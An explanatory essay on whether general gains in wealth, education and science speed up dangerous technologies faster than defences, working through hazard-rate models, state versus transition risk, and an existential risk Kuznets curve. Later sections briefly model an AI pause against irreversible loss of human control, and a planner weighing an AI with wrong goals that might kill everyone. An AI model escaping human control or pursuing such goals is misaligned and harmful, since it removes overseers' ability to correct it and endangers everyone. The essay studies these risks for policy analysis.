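# Whether general improvements in human capability accelerate dangerous technologies

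## The worry and the concepts it uses

A broad intervention is an attempt to improve the long-term future by raising general abilities or conditions rather than by targeting a specific risk. The usual examples are faster science, greater wealth, better education and more competent institutions. Many people who favour broad interventions are longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations. Nobody knows which dangers those generations will face, and a capable society can work on most of them. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead contrasts broad attempts, such as improving education for talented young people, with targeted ones, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth, and treats the two as ends of a spectrum. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* reports that Beckstead and others defended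 the broad end by arguing that an altruist in 1500 or 1800 could not have named today's problems but could have promoted science or peace. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's reply that most present risk comes from technologies invented since the mid-twentieth century, which people can work on directly.

Broad interventions raise general capability, meaning humanity's overall power to get things done through knowledge, wealth, skill and organisation. Beckstead's (2013) talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* described the broad approach as enhancing humanity's capacity to deal with many possible challenges and opportunities. But the same capacity also makes people better at building dangerous things. If general gains speed dangerous technologies at least as much as they speed protection, a donor who pays for better schools or faster laboratories to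 make the future safer may make it more dangerous.

### The case for the worry

The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early version of this worry in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He held that technologies are always beneficial, directly or indirectly, but that their consequences tend to increase instability. He thought that industrial societies had for two centuries absorbed the strains of growing power by spreading over more land and merging into larger political units, and that by the 1950s they were running out of room to expand. He saw the result most clearly in war, where even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could be decisive before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

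The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a later passage of the same essay, in which von Neumann calls technological power an "ambivalent achievement" and says that "its danger is intrinsic." On this view, useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that nobody can separate them in advance. Nielsen himself says that deeper understanding of the world leads to more powerful technologies, which let individuals and small groups do more good and more damage. He asks whether science will one day discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple and inexpensive procedure that a few people of ordinary education could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that someone will find one if discovery continues under existing institutions, and he thinks that AI systems far more capable than people would make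 this happen sooner. He presents this as an opinion and does not try to prove it.

His best evidence that harmless-looking knowledge can lead to weapons is the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that it would never go off. A person needed relativity, particle physics and the mathematics of branching processes to see why two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city, and Einstein did not develop relativity with bombs in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a smaller case in *Existential Risks* (2002). Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus to control pest mice accidentally made a strain of mousepox with 100% mortality. It killed half of the vaccinated mice, and the work soon appeared in the open literature.

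Such cases show that general progress contributes to hazards, but it contributes to defences too. Bostrom expects genetic medicine to yield better cures and vaccines, and says only that nothing guarantees that defence will keep pace. Beckstead points out that whatever sped up technology in the past also let people track large asteroids sooner, which reduced a natural risk. Showing that general gains make the future more dangerous therefore requires a reason to think that they help protection less, or later, than they help build dangerous things.

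Bostrom makes an argument about self-replicating nanotechnology, microscopic machines that could copy themselves and consume the biosphere. A destructive replicator looks considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, and a single release could be enough. Once many parties have the technology, its further spread becomes very hard to stop. The argument is strong, but it concerns machines that did not exist when he wrote. It applies to other hazards only to the extent that they too are easier to build than to defend against, which excludes hazards such as asteroids that do not become more dangerous as people learn more physics.

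### Catastrophe, hazard rate and survival

The worry is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's definition covers anything that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He concludes that a permanent failure to develop would also be an existential catastrophe, because it would curtail humanity's potential. This matters for any proposal to avoid the danger by stopping technology altogether.

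*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of how growth affects survival, measures the danger using the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through any one year is 99.9%, and the chance of getting through a hundred years is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%. The chance of catastrophe within the century is therefore about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because each year's 0.1% risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened in an earlier year.

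Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time. Writing X for cumulative risk and S for the probability of survival, the relation is

S = e^(−X).

The same formula works for a limited period. A hundred years at 0.1% add 0.1 to X, so the probability of surviving the century is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, as before. X can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% forever, X would grow without limit and the probability of lasting survival would be zero. The probability of having survived so far would fall slowly, to about 37% after a thousand years and under 1% after five thousand. If the rate instead halved every century, the contributions of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on would total 0.2, and humanity would have about an 82% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

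A future of unlimited length is therefore possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough. A rate that halves each time the elapsed time doubles falls too slowly, because the total hazard still grows without limit. Anyone who thinks the present rate is high and still hopes for a long future has to believe that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period, when humanity can already destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe, the time of perils. According to the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman expects it to last only a few centuries, partly because he thinks wealth and technology will make people immune to natural disasters.

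In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the hypothesis is probably false. He calculates the chance of surviving N centuries as (1 − r)^N, where r is the risk in each century. His pessimistic figure for r is 20%, equivalent to roughly double the yearly rate used above. At that level of risk, humanity would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving five centuries and a one-in-nine chance of surviving ten. So a pessimist needs the perilous period to be short as well as temporary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept Thorstad's complaint that most writers have asserted the hypothesis without much defence, and they try to defend it using economics.

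The dispute matters here because the speed of progress can change the odds of long-run survival only if long-run survival is possible. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed, and slowing down could only delay it.

### Faster along the same path, or onto another

Beckstead distinguishes speeding up development from changing its trajectory, two effects that people tend to merge when they talk about "progress". He uses "development trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the world's future unfolds, including how rich people are at each date, which technologies they have, and how well their lives go. Speeding up development makes the world reach points on the same trajectory earlier, whereas a trajectory change puts it on a different one. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so his main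 contribution was to make it arrive earlier. The framers of the United States Constitution, by contrast, could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is hard to alter and still shapes policy. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change.

On this accounting, a speed-up by itself is worth little. Beckstead puts the expected duration of humanity's future at ten billion years or more, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, whereas the present period could realistically bring progress forward by a few decades at best. But a speed-up can also change the risk, and he gives a rough calculation of how much that could matter. He assumes a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers over the next hundred years, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear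 war ends in extinction. If humanity passed through the same period in 99 years, the chance of war would fall to 0.99%. The risk of extinction would then fall by one in a hundred million, which is worth 100 expected years.

In Beckstead's calculation, one year of acceleration is worth a hundred years through its effect on risk, so the important question is whether acceleration raises or lowers risk. Beckstead does not claim to know. He accepts that someone else's calculation might show a loss of 100 years, but he thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel out. His calculation also assumes that everything bearing on nuclear war moves forward together. This is uniform acceleration, in which every technology is brought forward in the same order and proportion. A general gain that sped up weapons but not safeguards would change the order of events, and therefore the trajectory.

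Bostrom's term "differential technological development" concerns the order in which technologies arrive. It means slowing dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Bostrom argued that a ban on a commercially valuable technology is unlikely to be fully effective, so people can realistically influence only how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. Nielsen makes the related point that the danger from widely held intercontinental missiles depends on whether an effective shield comes before or after them.

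Bostrom called advances that help offence and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective, unless responsible countries make them. In the same pages, he recommended superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, partly because it would speed up progress in nanotechnology and so shorten the "period of vulnerability" between dangerous replicators and adequate defences. These remarks are in tension, because if danger accumulates during the period of vulnerability, speeding up both sides equally is not neutral.

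### A hazard in year 20 and its defence in year 25

Suppose that a dangerous technology is due in year 20 and the defence against it in year 25, leaving people exposed for five years. If a general gain in capability speeds up work on both by 25%, people complete 1.25 years' worth of work each year. The technology then arrives in year 16 and the defence in year 20, so the gap shrinks to four years. If the gain speeds up work on only the dangerous technology, it still arrives in year 16, but the defence remains due in year 25 and the gap grows to nine years.

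The table adds a hazard rate of 1% for each exposed year and assumes that the defence removes the danger completely once it is in place. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What speeds up by 25% | Hazard arrives | Defence arrives | Exposed years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 20 | Year 25 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Hazard and defence | Year 16 | Year 20 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Hazard only | Year 16 | Year 25 | 9 | 8.6% |
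| Defence only | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0 | 0% |

The danger begins four years earlier in the second row than in the first, but the total risk is lower. Someone who looked only at when the hazard arrives would count the speed-up as harmful. The defence does not need the full speed-up to keep the gap from growing. With the hazard at year 16, a defence that arrives by year 21 keeps the exposure at five years, which requires work on the defence to go about 19% faster. The speed-up adds to risk only if that work speeds up by less. An intervention is differentially protective when it adds more to protection than to hazard, so that total risk falls. In this example, even an equal speed-up of both meets that definition.

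The row that a real intervention most resembles depends partly on whether the general improvement helps people develop the dangerous technology. More wealth or education may increase the number of people who can build it, or may make little difference if a lack of knowledge or money was not what held builders back.

The gain may not reach the defence equally. Some protective work may run on a timetable that extra talent and money hardly affect, in which case the third row applies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct an extreme case in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology accelerates. Cumulative risk then goes from finite to infinite, and the probability of survival drops to zero.

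Knowing both dates does not settle whether the timing changes total risk. The table is based on state risk, which accumulates for as long as a dangerous technology exists, so a shorter gap is safer. Transition risk comes from developing the technology in the first place, so shortening the wait for a defence would not remove the risk taken in the first trial.

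## What happens to risk when all technology speeds up together

A lasting gain in education or wealth would advance thousands of technologies at once, some of them dangerous, some protective and many both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent the whole state of technology as one number, A, which rises over time. In their model, the hazard rate δ depends only on A and reflects the net effect of all these technologies. For example, a given level of A might include a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, which raises the hazard rate, along with quick detection of new diseases and fast vaccine development, which lower it.

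The simplest version of their model has no government, no safety budget and no choice about which technologies to use. Technologies arrive in a fixed order and people can affect only the pace, so this version models uniform acceleration.

### Moving faster along a fixed path

In this notation, cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A) dt.

Because technology passes through every level exactly once on its way up, the same risk can also be added up level by level instead of year by year. The time that humanity spends on a small step in technology, dA, is the size of the step divided by the speed of progress. Writing v for that speed, dt equals dA/v, and so

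X = ∫ (δ(A)/v) dA,

where the sum now runs over all levels of technology from today's upwards. Speed appears only in the denominator. The risk at each level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time spent there, and going faster shortens the time without changing the rate.

Suppose humanity has to pass through two risky stages before it reaches a safe one. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year in the first stage and 0.4% in the second, and at normal speed each stage takes fifty years. The numbers are illustrative.

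| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Years at 0.1% a year | 50 | 25 |
| Years at 0.4% a year | 50 | 25 |
| Chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe over all time | 22.1% | 11.8% |

People living through the first fifty years would correctly see that faster progress had more than doubled their risk in that period, but the slower world would still have the entire dangerous second stage ahead of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that people may think an acceleration lowers the chance of survival at the time, when it actually raises it.

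This result depends on the final stage being safe. If even a small constant hazard rate remained there forever, the chance of lasting survival would be zero at either speed, because a temporary acceleration can remove only a finite amount of risk.

A permanent acceleration can sometimes do more. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to 1/A. If A grows by a fixed amount each year, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for lasting survival. If A grows as the square of time, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t², so cumulative risk is finite and lasting survival is possible.

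Even when catastrophe is certain in the long run, acceleration can change when it happens. At a constant hazard rate, the expected time until catastrophe is one divided by the rate, so a world could expect to last 10,000 years at 0.01% a year but only 1,000 at 0.1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy in this way.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain. They assume that every level of technology carries some positive hazard rate, so a society that stopped at any level would face that rate forever. They also imagine a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs, heavily polluting industrialisation and biotechnological hazards again. If such setbacks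 kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

The certainty comes partly from leaving policy out of the model, where only new technology can lower the hazard rate. In reality, a society that had stopped inventing things could still lower it by dismantling its warheads or improving relations between rival governments. The result is a good reason to doubt that stopping technological development is safe, but it does not show that a peaceful society with fixed technology would be doomed.

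### A ten-year leap

Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate how much a uniform acceleration might be worth. They set today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. Technology grows by 2% a year, and for now the hazard rate grows in step with it. They then suppose that technology jumps to the level it would otherwise reach in ten years, which multiplies the level of technology, A, by e^0.2, or about 1.22.

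The jump removes the risk that humanity would have faced during those ten years:

∫₀¹⁰ 0.001 e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011.

The probability of survival is e^(−X), where X is cumulative risk, so lowering X by 0.011 multiplies that probability by about 1.011. In their simulation, which also lets richer societies spend more on safety, the probability of survival from today onwards is about 65%, and the leap raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. Immediately after the leap, the hazard rate would be 0.122% instead of 0.1%, even though cumulative risk would be lower.

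Ten years of progress for the whole world is far more than any donor could buy. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* suggests that advancing progress by even one year might take something like a year's work by everyone alive, and that the best opportunities might advance it by days. On Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figures, bringing everything forward by one day would raise the probability of survival by about two in a million. That is not trivial to a longtermist, since Beckstead valued a one-in-a-million reduction in risk at 10,000 expected years.

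However, a slight imbalance in the leap could erase this gain. A 65% chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.431, and the ten-year leap reduces this to about 0.420. If vaccine development, for example, lagged a little behind everything else and this left the hazard rate 3% higher at every later level of technology, the whole benefit would be lost. An imbalance that small would be very hard to detect in the effects of a real programme, so the calculation cannot establish whether a real programme helps, even if every number in it is right.

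The benefit also depends on the lead being permanent. If someone makes a set of inventions slightly earlier than others would have, and later inventions arrive when they would have anyway, humanity only spends a few years at a higher level of technology, which adds to cumulative risk if that level is more dangerous. On the same figures, a ten-year lead that vanished after five years would add about 0.001 to cumulative risk instead of subtracting 0.011. Edison's light bulb may have been such an advance, if having it earlier did little to speed up later inventions.

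### When safety does not speed up

The argument so far assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate accelerates together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample is the case in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. The hazard rate in it is the product of technology and a safety factor:

δ = A × (1 + t)^(−2).

Technology, A, grows as (1 + t)^k, so a larger k means faster growth. The safety factor, which might stand for policies and tools, shrinks over time as (1 + t)^(−2), regardless of A. Multiplying the two gives a hazard rate of (1 + t)^(k−2). Cumulative risk is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is 1 or more, so an acceleration that moves k from below 1 to above it reduces the long-run probability of survival to zero.

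If t is measured in centuries and the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year, setting k to 0.5 gives a cumulative risk of 0.2 and a probability of lasting survival of about 82%. With k at 1.5, the hazard rate still falls, but only in proportion to one over the square root of 1 + t. The probability of surviving 99 centuries is then about 17%, compared with 84% when k is 0.5, and it keeps falling towards zero. Safety measures improve equally quickly in both cases, but when k is 1.5, technology adds danger too quickly for them to limit cumulative risk.

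The probability of survival drops to zero in this example only because the acceleration is permanent and raises k above 1. A one-off leap that put technology a century ahead while k stayed at 0.5 would reduce the probability from 82% to about 79%. The same leap would have increased it if the safety factor had moved forward too. The example is also extreme because it assumes that technology only adds danger and that all protection comes from elsewhere.

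The benefit of acceleration comes from developing safety measures sooner, but markets may favour dangerous technologies. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, treats the probability of extinction as depending on a stock of dangerous capability and a stock of defensive capacity. Firms have strong reasons to add to the first, because capability brings profits, and weaker reasons to add to the second, because the benefits of defences go largely to rivals and future generations. If general progress mostly gives these firms more resources, it will not increase both stocks equally.

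### Risk from the act of developing a technology

Everything above concerns state risk. Transition risk comes from invention itself, which Bostrom has compared to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a destructive one.

To cover this case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well as on its level:

δ = c × A^α × v^ζ.

Here c is a constant, α determines whether more advanced technologies are more dangerous to develop, and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. Adding up risk over levels of technology, as before, means dividing the hazard rate by v, so the risk of each step is proportional to v^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the number of years each step takes.

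| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Time per step | Risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | × 1 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.5 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 0.5 | × 1.41 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 0.5 | × 2 |

Acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1.

The economist Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model has ζ equal to 1. Each new technology is like a pull of the trigger, and the chance of dying depends on the number of pulls, not the time between them. If humanity runs ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, it has a 90.4% chance of avoiding one whether the experiments take ten years or five. People in the model choose how many experiments to run, and the best policy is to stop at the level of technology where the benefits of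 another experiment no longer justify the risk.

Whether ζ is above or below 1 depends on how overlapping experiments affect each other. An accident or near miss in one laboratory can improve the design of the next experiment only if that experiment has not already begun. Where such lessons matter, running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them in sequence, and ζ is above 1. Shared precautions lower ζ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for early signs of a pandemic, which reduces the risk from biological experiments by the same proportion however many are under way. Safety equipment that each laboratory needs for itself does not have this effect. In the version of their model where a government responds to risk with shared precautions, acceleration can lower risk even at some values of ζ above 1.

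ζ is a free parameter in the model. The model shows what follows from each value, but determining whether faster progress would make gene synthesis or advanced AI more dangerous to develop requires an estimate of ζ from another source.

### Why the safest speed is above zero

The world faces both state risk and transition risk, and faster technological growth can lower the first while raising the second. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that a growing body of work on growth and existential risk treats stagnation as perfectly safe, which it cannot be if any risky technology already exists. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high."

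The new version keeps the 2024 results on transition risk. In a passage from it quoted in 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that merely bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves cumulative risk unchanged. Faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (ζ above 1 in the earlier formula), meaning that each extra unit of speed adds more hazard than the one before. They add that this effect can make the risk-minimising growth rate finite, but that the rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk.

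A small calculation shows why. Call today's speed of progress 1, and suppose that at this speed state risk contributes 0.04% a year and transition risk 0.06%. Suppose also that the transition hazard rises with the square of speed, so that ζ is 2. The risk that humanity takes for each year's worth of progress, measured at today's speed, is then

0.04%/v + 0.06% × v.

At today's speed this comes to 0.10%. At double speed it is 0.14%, because the extra transition risk outweighs the time saved. At half speed it is 0.11%, and at a tenth of today's speed about 0.41%, because humanity spends ten years exposed to existing dangers for every year's worth of progress. The lowest risk, about 0.098%, comes at roughly 82% of today's speed. The safest speed cannot be zero, because the state-risk term grows without limit as v approaches zero. Without state risk, only the second term would remain, and slower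 would always be safer.

The safest speed can still be far below the present one. If state risk contributed 0.01% and transition risk 0.09%, the same calculation would put the safest speed at a third of today's. 2PM concludes from the paper that caution belongs in "steering and reinforcement, not in braking", but this does not follow. A safest speed above zero rules out stopping permanently, but the world could still be moving at three times that speed.

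To know whether the world is moving faster or slower than the safest speed, we would need to know how much of today's hazard comes from things that already exist. Estimates of total risk do not include this. The Australian Treasury lecture cites Ord's figure of one in six for the chance of extinction over the coming century. That figure could be right if most of the risk came from existing arsenals, but it could also be right if staying at the present level of technology were fairly safe, because much of the risk might come from technologies that nobody has built yet. Speeding up would be safer in one case and slowing down in the other.

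### Slowing down and stopping for good

Slowing down and stopping can have opposite effects on risk, though people often treat slowing down as a milder form of stopping. If all risk is transition risk, stopping for good is the safest course because humanity never attempts the more advanced experiments, whereas slowing down only delays them. Under the Russian roulette model, there is therefore a reason to stop at some point, but slowing down before then does not reduce the risk. If ζ is below 1, going slowly is worse than going quickly, though stopping would be better than either.

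In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines how a temporary pause in advanced AI development would affect risk, using the accounting from the latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. The hazard is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. State risk accrues for each month that an AI model of a given capability is in use, and transition risk, with ζ equal to 1, accrues for each gain in capability. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. A pause halts transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues to accrue because the existing models remain in use.

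Gan's scenario covers the period between the full automation of software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. These numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurement, so the direction of the results deserves more weight than their size.

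Gan first supposes that safety research achieves nothing. A rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety work then stretches the period from 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the world spends longer with dangerous systems. A twelve-month pause at the very start lowers the chance by 4.7 points. The early models carry little state risk, so waiting with them adds little danger, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so developers afterwards move more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises risk instead. The benefit of the early pause would shrink or reverse if ζ were above 1, because the faster catch-up would itself add risk.

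When safety research works, the rule that raised risk by 5.4 points instead lowers it by 15 to 71 points across ten assumptions about how the research works. The slower schedule still adds months of exposure, but researchers use those months to make every later model safer. As in the counterexample with the fixed safety factor, people have a reason to go slower when protection accumulates with time rather than with technology.

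### Whether progress also brings forward humanity's end

The choice of speed affects more than survival. People usually want progress because it makes life better, and in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord asks whether this reason still holds given that humanity will not last for ever. He considers a burst of progress that leaves science, technology, wealth, institutions and values all one year ahead of where they would have been.

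If quality of life is generally rising, speeding up all progress by a year would tend to make later years better, but the effect on the total over humanity's lifetime depends on what brings about the end. Progress does not affect the date of some possible ends, such as the sun burning out or an asteroid impact. In that case, humanity skips one year at today's quality of life and gains one at the final quality, which may be much higher. Other ends come from human activity, such as nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy. If these also arrive a year earlier, humanity skips a year at today's quality without gaining one at the end.

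Ord gives the arithmetic. Write v₀ for the value of a year of human life on Earth as it is now, v₁ for the value of a year at the end of humanity's future, and d for the number of years by which progress advances. With a fixed end date, the advance is worth approximately

(v₁ − v₀) × d.

If the end moves forward as well, the advance is worth approximately

−v₀ × d.

If humanity's final years were ten times as good as present ones, advancing progress by a year would gain the equivalent of nine present years with a fixed end date for humanity, and lose one present year otherwise. The advance would be good on average if the chance of a fixed end date exceeded 10%. Its value doesn't depend directly on whether humanity's future lasts a million years or a billion.

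Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely, and he says he is not arguing that progress is bad. He argues that even careful histories of how progress has improved people's lives cannot settle whether more progress is desirable, because they leave out its effect on how long humanity lasts. He suspects that economists have missed this problem because their models usually have no end date, so however far the future is brought forward, there is always more to follow. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due.

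Ord's pessimistic case can be reconciled with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion that an advance lowers risk or leaves the chance of survival unchanged, because the effect depends on the kind of risk. Ord's simplest model brings humanity's end forward by exactly as much as everything else, so humanity goes through the same stages but spends less time on them. That fits transition risk with ζ equal to 1, where the dangerous experiments lie at fixed points along the path. With state risk, an advance also lets humanity avoid the danger of the year it skips. Ord acknowledges that avoiding this risk could make an advance valuable again, even when human activity causes the end.

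One can work out when it does. Let h be the present hazard rate and W the expected value of the whole future. An advance of one year saves h × W by skipping a year of risk and loses v₀ by skipping a year of life, so its net value is

h × W − v₀.

At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a one-year advance is worthwhile if the expected future is worth more than a thousand years at today's quality. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% forever and life never improved, the expected future would be worth exactly a thousand such years, and the gain and the loss would cancel. If the time of perils is real and a long, safe future follows it, the expected future is worth vastly more. If it were worth a million such years, a one-year advance would be worth about a thousand of them.

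The possible gain under state risk is therefore far larger than the loss in Ord's pessimistic case, which is a single year. This favours advancing progress if those are the only two possibilities and the advance is perfectly even. It does not favour advancing progress if ζ might be well above 1 or protection might lag behind, since either could reduce the probability of survival and put the same enormous W at risk.

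Ord also considers a permanent speed-up, which makes humanity go through its entire future faster. If human activity causes the end and the end comes proportionally sooner, a 1% speed-up shortens the future by about 1% and destroys about 1% of its value, a much greater loss than one year. But he doubts that altruists can often cause a permanent speed-up. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so a person who had started it early would probably have brought it forward without changing the long-run pace. If the same is true of better schools or faster laboratories today, their effects resemble the ten-year leap more than a permanent speed-up, and they could not save a world that was otherwise doomed.

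Ord thinks that advancing some kinds of progress relative to others could change how long humanity lasts much more than advancing everything together. If advancing everything together were harmful but advancing certain parts were beneficial, advancing the remaining parts would have to be even more harmful, which he points out is awkward for people who defend progress in general. Technological, scientific and economic progress made nuclear weapons and climate change possible, so he suggests that the case for progress might become a case for moral and institutional progress, and perhaps for delaying the rest.

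## Whether richer societies buy enough safety

People can also lower the hazard rate by giving up some consumption for safety, whether by funding pandemic detection or by banning a profitable but dangerous technology. If richer societies make such sacrifices more readily, a broad gain in wealth brings dangerous technologies sooner but also makes people willing to control them sooner.

### Why survival becomes worth more as people get richer

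Trammell and Aschenbrenner add this choice to their model. They measure consumption, C, in multiples of the level at which life is only just worth living. The benefit of a year of life, or its utility, is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ).

The number γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1.5, the value used in the simulation, utility is 2 − 2/√C, which always rises with consumption (C) but never reaches 2.

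| Consumption | Utility of a year | Utility lost by giving up 1% of consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.0050 | 2 |
| 9 (roughly today) | 1.33 | 0.0033 | 4 |
| 36 | 1.67 | 0.0017 | 10 |
| 144 | 1.83 | 0.0008 | 22 |

When consumption rises to four times today's level, a year of life becomes 25% more valuable in terms of utility, and giving up 1% of consumption hurts half as much. People will therefore pay 2.5 times as large a share of their consumption for the same improvement in their chance of survival, which economists call a wealth effect. The simulation assumes that a year of life today is worth four years' consumption, which roughly matches an estimate of five for the United States in 2019.

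### A planner who can trade consumption for safety

The hazard rate in this version of the model is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

A, the level of technology, now also sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of this potential consumption that they keep, so actual consumption is A times x. If x is 1, people adopt every technology as it arrives and spend nothing on safety. If x is 0.9, they give up a tenth of their potential consumption through safety spending or bans. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the danger, α determines how fast danger grows with technology, and β determines how strongly giving up consumption reduces it. The simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, and giving up a tenth of potential consumption cuts it by 19%.

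Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society can always make itself safer by spending all its new wealth on safety and keeping consumption constant. For example, if α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology and halving x changes the hazard rate by a factor of 2 × ¼, which halves it. If β were smaller than α, the hazard rate would rise even if all new wealth went to safety, and people could contain it only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

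A planner chooses x at every date to maximise expected utility, discounting the future by 2% a year. Someone who discounts at this rate gives almost no weight to people living a thousand years from now, so the planner is not a longtermist. Once it is worth paying for safety at all, the planner gives up consumption until

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v,

where v is the expected value of the future. The left side measures what people gain from consuming slightly more, and the right side measures what they expect to lose from the extra risk. At low levels of technology the left side is larger even when people spend nothing on safety, because they are poor and the hazard rate is low. The planner therefore accepts every new technology, and the hazard rate rises. Later, as people grow richer and the danger increases, the right side catches up and the planner begins to make sacrifices.

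### Why survival requires γ above 1

Dividing both sides of that equation by βv gives the hazard rate that the planner accepts:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv).

If γ is above 1, the top of this fraction shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. The value of the future levels off because utility has a ceiling. Consumption grows exponentially in the model, so the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially and cumulative risk is finite.

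If γ is below 1, utility has no ceiling. As people get richer, the value of the future and the value of a further 1% of consumption grow at the same rate, so the planner accepts the same hazard rate forever. At γ = 1, the hazard rate falls, but still too slowly. The table uses the simulation's other values, including 2% growth in technology.

| γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Lasting survival |
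|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Settles at 0.2% a year | Impossible |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Impossible |
| 1.1 | Shrinks by about 0.1% of itself each year | Possible |
| 1.5 | Shrinks by 0.4% of itself each year | Possible |
| 2 | Shrinks by about 0.7% of itself each year | Possible |

In another calculation, a planner's choices change sharply around γ = 1. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner deciding whether to hand the economy over to an advanced AI. Growth would rise from 1.75% to 30% a year, but the AI might have the wrong goals and kill everyone immediately. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 45% if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% if γ is 2.

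Most empirical estimates put γ above 1, which is why both pairs of economists favour such values. But those estimates come from individual behaviour, such as how people spread their spending over time. Growiec and Prettner caution that nobody knows whether the same number describes humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They also suggest that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision about AI, and that these people may be unusually tolerant of such risks.

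### The existential risk Kuznets curve

The economist Simon Kuznets proposed that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops, and economists have since used his name for other curves of this shape. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call their curve, in which existential risk rises and then falls, an "existential risk Kuznets curve". It gives an economic reason to believe in a time of perils that ends once people are rich enough to pay for safety.

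In the simulation, the hazard rate rises from today's 0.1% a year to roughly 0.18% over the next 25 years, then begins to fall, eventually by about 0.4% of its value each year. At that pace it takes more than 170 years to halve, and it stays above 0.01% a year for about seven centuries. More than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk from today onwards comes after the peak.

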